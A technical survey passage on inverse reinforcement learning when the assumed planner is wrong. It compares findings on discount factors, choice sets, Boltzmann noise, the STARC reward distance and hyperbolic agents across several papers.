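### Assuming a shorter horizon than the demonstrator's

In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue that when data are scarce, an observer can get better results by assuming a lower discount factor than the demonstrator's, even if the observer knows the true one. Their demonstrator is optimal with γ = 0.99. The observer uses a lower value, γ̂, both to infer the reward and then to plan with that reward.

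A long horizon gives the observer many ways to explain each action. Suppose no square's reward exceeds 1, an agent that reaches a good square stays there, and the observer requires each observed step to be worth at least 0.1 more than a step the other way. With γ̂ = 0.99, a reward almost 300 moves away could explain the step, so any square on a 10-by-10 board is a possible target. With γ̂ = 0.5, the target must be within 4 moves. The long-horizon observer can easily overfit by choosing a distant target that fits the few observed steps but gives wrong directions everywhere else. The short-horizon observer avoids this but is biased, because it has to invent rewards along the route if the demonstrator is heading for a square 10 moves away.

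Xu and colleagues express the trade as a bound on the true reward lost by the resulting policy. Let *x* = 1/(1 − γ̂), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true γ is 0.99, the bound simplifies to

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; (100 - x) + c\,x^2, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{2L}{N}}$$

*N* is the number of observed state-action pairs, and *L* grows with the logarithm of the number of policies the observer could infer. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead than the demonstrator, and the second is the loss from overfitting. If *c* is fixed, the best *x* is 1/(2*c*), so the best horizon gets longer with more data.

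The bound is too loose to predict actual losses. With 100 observations on a 100-square board, its lowest possible value is about 99, while the most an agent could earn is 100. The proof also has gaps. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues derive an overfitting term that grows with *N* instead of shrinking. Their claim that a lower γ̂ leaves fewer possible policies holds only if, in each state, the same action gives the highest immediate reward under every candidate reward function. Otherwise, an observer with γ̂ = 0 could explain any behaviour by attaching a reward to each observed action.

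The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used two gridworlds, one with 4 goals on 100 squares and one with 6 goals on 225, and two boards on which rewards depended on the colours of nearby objects. Moves went in a random direction 10% of the time. They generated ten boards for each task and tested both a modified version of Ng and Russell's original method and maximum-entropy IRL, for which the true horizon was 20 steps. They counted the states in which the machine chose a different action from the demonstrator.

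For every task, algorithm and amount of data, the best assumed horizon was shorter than the true one. With little data, the number of wrong actions fell and then rose sharply as the horizon lengthened. The best horizon was long when data were very scarce, shorter with a moderate amount and longer again with more. Xu and colleagues say a long horizon helps when data are very scarce because it lets the observer generalise from a few observed actions to squares it has never seen. Their bound does not capture this benefit.

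Part of the advantage in the maximum-entropy test may come from the data. For each assumed horizon, Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations of that length and kept the total number of steps the same. With 100 steps, a horizon of 20 gives five starting points and a horizon of 5 gives twenty, so observers with shorter horizons saw more of the board. This does not affect the other algorithm, whose results were similar.

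An observer can choose the horizon without knowing the true reward. Xu and colleagues inferred rewards from 80% of the data under 20 different discount factors, then kept the discount factor that best predicted the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing with access to the demonstrator's whole policy. But this method selects for predicting actions correctly, and Shah and colleagues' experiments showed that a meaningless reward can still predict actions accurately. A short horizon may help a machine copy the demonstrator while making the inferred reward less accurate, and Xu and colleagues did not measure the error in the reward.

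### Options the demonstrator never had

A choice reveals a preference only in relation to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper one. An observer who thinks the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Similarly, the myopic agent in the earlier example went to the treat without considering the prize.

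Another small example shows how much the assumed options matter. A demonstrator receives a reward of −1 for each lava square on its route and always takes the best route available to it. The observer considers three equally likely rewards per lava square, −1, 0 or 1, and assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

| Lava squares on the available routes | On the chosen route | On the routes the observer assumes | Dislikes lava | Indifferent | Likes lava |
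|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 5 | 66% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 2, 5 | 72% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 5, 6 | 5 | 5, 6 | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| 5, 6 | 5 | 0, 2, 5, 6 | 1% | 48% | 51% |
| 5, 6 | 5 | 0, 2, 5 | 0.5% | 26% | 74% |

In the second row, the wrong assumption helps. The observer thinks the demonstrator rejected a route with two lava squares. The demonstrator never did, but it would have, so the observer learns something true. In the last row, the chosen route is the worst of those the observer considers, so the observer concludes that the demonstrator likes lava. Adding the route with six lava squares weakens this conclusion, because a demonstrator that likes lava would have taken that route.

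Freedman and colleagues tested these errors on four 20-by-20 gridworlds. The reward combined a bonus for a goal square with unknown weights for lava and for each step taken. They listed every route that would be optimal under some candidate reward, then drew random subsets of these routes to serve as the demonstrator's options and the options the observer assumed. They tested each kind of error on 24 pairs of subsets. They measured regret against what the observer would have earned by assuming the correct options, so negative regret means the error helped.

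| Assumed options compared with the real ones | Was the best option available to the demonstrator? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Some added | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Some added | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that this symmetry makes the expected regret zero if the demonstrator would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version. The regrets cancel because swapping the sets reverses their sign. Individual errors can still do harm, and a real observer may be much more likely to add options than to omit them.

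One case, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the large average in the last row. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so serious failures were uncommon in these random tests, but they could be far worse than the typical result.

A more realistic test shows that a single option the demonstrator never considered can be enough to mislead an observer who assumes it did. On a fifth gridworld, the demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal, as a person might after hearing the word "goal". The best route avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the demonstrator did not consider it and took a long route through lava. The observer assumed that the demonstrator had rejected the safe route and inferred a very inaccurate reward, with a regret of 0.67.

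Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers should err towards assuming too many options. This makes the worst error less likely, since the assumed set will more often include something worse than the chosen option. The apparent benefit of added options when the best one is available is weak evidence for this advice, because a mean of −0.04 is well within the sampling error of about 0.1. Assuming more options also gives the observer fewer chances to detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy, because the demonstrator will less often do something outside the assumed set.

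Assuming a lower β also limits the damage from this error. In the last row of the lava example, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the true reward from 0.5% to 25% and reduces the probability that the demonstrator likes lava from 74% to 42%.

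## Why the experiments and the theorems reach different verdicts

Hong and colleagues gave an observer the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities and found that the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed planner improved. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analysed the same two mistakes and concluded that even a very mild mismatch can lead to very large errors. The two results are compatible because they differ in how they score an inferred reward, which rewards the observer may consider, and whether they describe the typical case or the worst one.

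### When an assumed planner counts as robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the assumed planner *f* and the demonstrator's planner *g* as functions that turn a reward into a policy. The demonstrator has the true reward *R*. The observer sees its whole policy *g*(*R*), as if from unlimited data, and infers some reward *R̂* that explains it, so that *f*(*R̂*) = *g*(*R*). The assumed planner is robust to the demonstrator's if four conditions hold:

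1. Whenever *f*(*R̂*) = *g*(*R*), the rewards *R̂* and *R* are close enough.
2. Whenever *f* returns the same policy for two rewards, those two are also close enough, so inference works when there is no mismatch.
3. For every policy that *g* can produce, some reward makes *f* produce it too, so the observer never sees behaviour that it thinks impossible.
4. The two planners differ.

In the 2023 paper, "close enough" can mean either that both rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

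| Assumed planner | Mismatches that preserve the optimal policies | Mismatches that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any planner that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | A wrong bonus for randomness only |

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the demonstrator's most frequent action as the best one. If it is the best one, the observer identifies it correctly no matter how the demonstrator spreads its mistakes. This holds for the overly consistent agent from the two-action bandit, even though its squared reward error had no limit. Systematic bias, however, can make the wrong action the most frequent. A myopic agent usually walks to the nearer, smaller prize, so the observer wrongly concludes that walking there is best.

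In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, assuming Boltzmann rationality also worked better than assuming optimality. The theorem suggests that an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality should lose nothing when it watches a noiseless optimal agent, but their network lost about a quarter of the reward. Strictly, the theorem does not cover demonstrators that never take some actions, though Skalse and Abate expect most reasonable algorithms to handle them. The loss probably came from the approximate network and the search for a reward, neither of which is part of the theorem.

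### A distance based on how rewards rank policies

A test with only two outcomes cannot tell a small error from a large one. For the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate therefore used a distance called STARC (for standardised reward comparison), which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, had introduced. It takes three steps:

1. Remove everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies. This means potentials, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the average unchanged. Among all the rewards that differ only in these ways, keep the one with the smallest sum of squares, *c*(*R*).
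2. Divide *c*(*R*) by its length, so that doubling every reward has no effect.
3. Halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In between, it equals the sine of half the angle between the standardised rewards. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, but by their formula perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

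Suppose a machine switches to a policy that scores at least as high as its old one under the inferred reward. The true reward it loses, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least another constant times that distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

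They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the reward lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, the most widely used earlier measure. Estimates were much less accurate in Reacher, a continuous control task. Two rewards that differed only by a potential had an estimated distance of 0.90, although their true distance was 0. On the same scale, opposite rewards are 2 apart.

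### The same inference under different scores

Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between three options whose true values are 10, 9 and 0. The table scores four possible inferences.

| Inferred values | True reward kept | Kept if the first option disappears | Squared distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 0 | 100% | 100% | 14,661 | 0 |
| 9, 10, 0 | 90% | 100% | 2 | 0.09 |
| 10, 0, 9 | 100% | 0% | 162 | 0.82 |
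| 0, 9, 10 | 0% | 0% | 200 | 0.91 |

By squared distance, inferring 100, 90 and 0 is by far the largest error, even though the machine then behaves perfectly. Squared distance can also be small when the error is disastrous. If the true values were 0.1, 0.09 and 0 and the observer inferred −0.1, −0.09 and 0, the squared distance would be only 0.07, but the machine would choose the worst option.

Percent reward does not reveal the error in the learned reward 10, 0, 9 because the machine only ever chooses the first option. If that option disappears, the machine takes the third, which is worthless. STARC reveals the error before that happens because it depends on how the reward ranks every policy.

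Log loss has no column because it depends only on the probability the posterior gives the true reward. If the true reward gets 0.001 and one of the rows gets the other 0.999, the log loss is 6.9 whichever row it is. But a machine acting on that posterior could keep all, 90% or none of the reward, depending on the row.

STARC can also mislead, because it ignores how much the options differ in value. Suppose there are only two options, worth 10.005 and 9.995, and the observer infers the reverse. The STARC distance is 1, the largest possible, yet the machine still earns 99.9% of the maximum reward. That percentage, however, depends on an arbitrary zero. Subtracting 9.995 from both values changes no preference, but the machine would then earn 0%.

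### A discount factor wrong by 0.01

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor differs even slightly from the demonstrator's, the observer cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal planners in every environment where actions make a difference.

The proof uses potentials. Suppose an agent can go straight to an exit for a reward of 1, or pass through a side room first and get nothing. The demonstrator discounts with γ = 0.89 and goes straight to the exit. The observer assumes γ = 0.9 and considers adding a reward of 0.9*x* for entering the side room and a penalty of *x* for leaving it. These cancel after discounting with γ = 0.9, so the assumed planner behaves the same way for every *x*, and no amount of data can determine *x*.

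With the demonstrator's γ, they do not cancel, and the detour is worth 0.9*x* − 0.89*x* = 0.01*x*. If the algorithm returns *x* = 200, the detour is worth 2 and the inferred reward reverses the demonstrator's preference. A machine that planned with the observer's 0.9 would still go straight to the exit. But the theorem covers that case too, because two true rewards that are equivalent for the demonstrator can differ for such a machine.

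The example also shows that the inferred reward must be extreme. To reverse the preference, *x* must exceed 100, so the reward for entering the side room would have to be at least 90, compared with 1 for the exit. If the two discount factors differed by only 0.001, *x* would have to exceed 1,000. An algorithm that preferred small rewards would not choose such a solution. If the observer knew that every reward lay between −3 and 3, this method could change the value of the detour by at most 0.03.

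### Wrong transitions and small changes in behaviour

A similar theorem covers wrong transition probabilities, even if they are wrong for only one action in one state. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a board whose opposite edges join up. On the slippery version, an agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three moves slip in the same way. The following rewards fit their example:

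| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery board, trying to move right earns 1 on average under both rewards, trying to move left earns −1, and trying to move up or down earns 0, so agents with these two rewards behave identically. On a board without slipping, the diagonal movements never happen, so reward A favours going right and reward B favours going left.

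An observer who knows exactly how the slippery board works still cannot tell the rewards apart, and may make the wrong choice when a machine moves to the other board. The 2023 paper proves the general result that, for every standard planner, an observer who assumes the correct planner still has no guarantee of finding the optimal policies in an environment with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor. The example above depends on rewards for individual outcomes, and could not arise if the reward depended only on the current square and the attempted move.

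A third theorem concerns small changes in behaviour from any cause. An observer can cope with them only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different policies. This cannot hold for a planner whose policy changes continuously with the reward if the observer may consider every reward of a given size. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 chooses the option worth 10.005 over the one worth 9.995 50.25% of the time, so a slight habit of favouring the other option, or an unlucky sample, is enough to make an observer infer the opposite preference. Fixing the size of the reward does not help, because swapping the two values leaves the size unchanged.

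### Hyperbolic agents whose planner is known

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, AAAI 2025) proves that an observer may be unable to find the right policy for an agent that does not discount exponentially. This can happen even if the observer knows the agent's planner and sees its whole policy, so the cause is not a mismatch between the assumed and actual planners.

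The paper uses the example of joining a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the health benefit one step after that gives 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A naive agent joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't join. The paper adds a resolute agent, which keeps to its original plan and exercises.

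To see what an observer can miss, suppose that the agent is sophisticated but chooses with Boltzmann noise and β = 1. It then exercises 27% of the time once it has joined. Allowing for that, joining is worth −1 + 0.27 × (−16/2 + 30/3) = −0.46 at the start. Now change the membership cost to 0.60, the cost of exercise to 7 and the benefit to 12:

| | Original rewards | Changed rewards |
|---|---|---|
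| Value of exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |
| Value of joining, given the agent's own later choices | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Value of joining and then exercising for certain | 1 | −0.10 |

The agent behaves identically in both cases, so no observer can tell whether the agent would, at the start, welcome help sticking to the plan. This could not happen with exponential discounting, because two rewards that produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy always rank policies the same way.

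Knowing one of the rewards would solve the problem here. If the observer knew that membership costs 1, the agent's choices would determine the other two values. Similarly, in the earlier example with two treats and a prize, the observer could get tight bounds from hyperbolic agents because only the ratio between prize and treat was unknown.

### Objections to Hong and colleagues' theorem

Skalse and Abate object to squared distance for the reasons in the table of three options. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, because potential shaping alone can violate it. Strong log-concavity is the condition that keeps the reward error in proportion to the planner error. Skalse and Abate call it "rather opaque" and say that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined.

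*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* had already answered some of this. Hong and colleagues compared rewards directly because a machine may use a reward in an unseen environment. Some environments can amplify any small disagreement between two rewards, so the researchers could not limit the loss in performance without knowing the environment. They acknowledged that more robust measures exist, and they treated ambiguity between equally good rewards as a separate problem. To motivate log-concavity, they argued that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better.

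The objection to squared distance is stronger against the theorem than against the experiments. In the gridworlds, the only unknown was the value of the goal, and a competing square was always worth 1. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Both setups fixed the scale of the rewards, so the observer could not multiply every reward by ten without changing behaviour. In Lunar Lander, squared distance also measures how far from the pad a machine would aim.

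STARC does not address the concern about unseen environments either. Its guarantee holds for only one set of transition probabilities. For example, rewards A and B are at distance 0 on the slippery board, even though the optimal moves under A and B are in opposite directions on the other board.

The objection to log-concavity still stands. The experiments show errors that stay in proportion, as the condition implies, but they do not show that the condition holds for people. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

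### Which differences explain which disagreements

| | Score | What the observer sees | Demonstrator's noise | Rewards considered | Used in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Percent reward | Whole policy | None, or β = 1 | Any value on any square | Only to predict actions |
| Chan and colleagues, main test | Log loss | 3, 15 or 30 steps | Depends on the planner | 64 | No |
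| Hong and colleagues, gridworlds | Squared distance | Whole policy | Boltzmann | One unknown number | No |
| Skalse and Abate | STARC | Whole policy | Depends on the planner | Every reward function, unless restricted | The theorems allow it |

Hong and colleagues are optimistic about wrong discount factors and Skalse and Abate are not, probably because they consider different sets of rewards. An observer who has only one unknown number to infer cannot add 180 to the reward in one place and subtract 200 in another. Skalse and Abate similarly note that if only a single transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor need not lead to the wrong optimal policy. They expect that restricting the set of rewards could weaken some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. In a simulation it always does, because the experimenter draws the true reward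 from that set, but nobody can be sure that it does for a person.

The theorems also concern whether inference fails for any possible reward, so one counterexample is enough for a negative verdict, while an experiment measures how inference performs on the rewards that the experimenter tried. Skalse and Abate suggest connecting the two by finding a set of rewards that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability and proving robustness on that set. Kim and colleagues also prove that failures exist, by constructing a set of demonstrations that makes maximum-entropy inference fail. They do the same for methods that learn from ranked demonstrators.

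In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a synthesis of their work, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite Chan and colleagues as evidence that assuming the wrong planner can cause large errors and that reducing the mismatch reduces them. The second finding agrees with Hong and colleagues' results and doesn't contradict the theorems, because a more accurate model of the planner can help in most cases without guaranteeing anything in the worst case.

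Chan and colleagues also seem to disagree with Shah and colleagues. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the wrong planner for a biased agent could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour, but in Shah and colleagues' experiments it lowered the observer's score by at most a few points for most noiseless biased agents. Two differences probably explain this. Shah and colleagues showed the observer what the agent would do from every square, while Chan and colleagues showed it a walk of at most 30 steps. Shah and colleagues also measured percent reward, which mostly depends on whether the observer has found the best square, while Chan and colleagues used log loss, which counts a near miss as completely wrong.

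Neither study varied the score and the data separately, so their results can't show which matters more. Chan and colleagues' driving test, in which a very inaccurate reward still produced fairly good driving, suggests that the score matters a lot. Scoring their main test by lost reward as well as log loss would help settle the question.

The results on noise differ because the studies use different amounts of data and different candidate rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β does no harm if the observer has unlimited data and can rescale the reward. Ghosal and colleagues' observer, which did badly when it overestimated β, had limited data and could not rescale the reward. Shah and colleagues' observer failed when it assumed that a Boltzmann-rational agent was optimal. The theorem does not cover this case, because a strictly optimal planner cannot produce the agent's mistakes under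 most rewards.

Chan and colleagues found that some biases make an agent more informative, which matters mainly if the machine will act in a new environment. But their observer could identify the exact reward partly because it had a short list of candidates. If it had to consider every reward function, it could not choose between rewards A and B, even if it perfectly understood the Boltzmann-rational agent it was observing.

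In these experiments, only Shah and colleagues changed the environment after inferring the reward, by moving the walls. The exact planner's poor predictions on the altered boards look like the failure that Skalse and Abate describe. But the test scored predicted actions, so it does not show how much reward a machine would have lost on them.

### What the tester controls

In a simulated test, the same researcher writes both the demonstrator's planner and the assumed one, so every mismatch is one the researcher thought of. Often the two differ by only one number in an otherwise correct equation. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right bias at the wrong strength still helps, but they already knew which bias was right, which would be the hardest thing to find out about a human demonstrator.

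Hong and colleagues' test with ten people has a related weakness. They simulated increasingly accurate models of the demonstrators by mixing a near-optimal policy with one cloned from the demonstrators and gradually increasing the clone's share. This shows that the inferred reward improves when the assumed policy approaches the real one in this particular way. Theories of human planning don't improve by such steady mixing. A new theory might fix one error and introduce another, or predict ordinary behaviour better but do worse in the states that matter most for the reward.

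Most simulated agents also have one bias that never changes. Ghosal and colleagues combined two biases, and Giles and Chan used agents that learn, but no experiment covered here used an agent that is myopic when tired and careful when the stakes are high. The effect of such variation is hard to predict. A fixed bias can mislead an observer more as data accumulate, whereas varying biases might partly cancel out, or they might make it impossible to fit any single planner.

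The environments are also small. Chan and colleagues' main test has ten states, and Shah and colleagues' boards have fewer than 200 squares. Small environments make exact inference possible, but they also let the experimenter list everything the agent might care about. Kim and colleagues tested their method on fine-tuning a language model as well as on a gridworld. But the method replaces the assumed planner with a limit on each demonstrator's loss, so the results do not show how planner mismatch affects inference at that scale.

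### How simulated demonstrators differ from people

The most extensive comparison of human and simulated demonstrations comes from imitation learning. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks, varied more than 50 design choices, and measured how well the agents performed the tasks. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's.

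Two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a five-fingered hand, had demonstrations from both people and a trained program. The machine's performance and the best design both depended heavily on which kind it learned from. The machine's reward can be log *D* − log(1 − *D*) or −log(1 − *D*), where *D* is the probability the discriminator gives to the behaviour being the demonstrator's. With a standard correction for episodes of different lengths, the first formula did best on every task with simulated demonstrations, and the second did best with human ones. When people demonstrated the door task, the machine did better if the discriminator was given only the states they reached, without their actions.

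Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods tested only on artificial data may do badly with people. Skalse and Abate cite this study as evidence that human behaviour differs measurably from what the standard planners produce. It supports that claim only indirectly, because it measured how well machines imitate, not whether they recover a reward. Only two tasks had human data, and the simulated demonstrators were trained to perform well, with no deliberate biases. The results therefore count against using simulated experts in place of people, but they provide little evidence about simulated agents with humanlike errors.

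Some results carry over from simulation to people. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β improved inference from seven people's demonstrations, as it had for most of their simulated agents. In Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues found that people generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. This resembles the behavior of the simulated pilots that had a wrong model of how the craft moves. Both tests used simple games with assigned goals, so the experimenters could compare the inferred reward with the one they had given, which isn't possible when people pursue their own goals.
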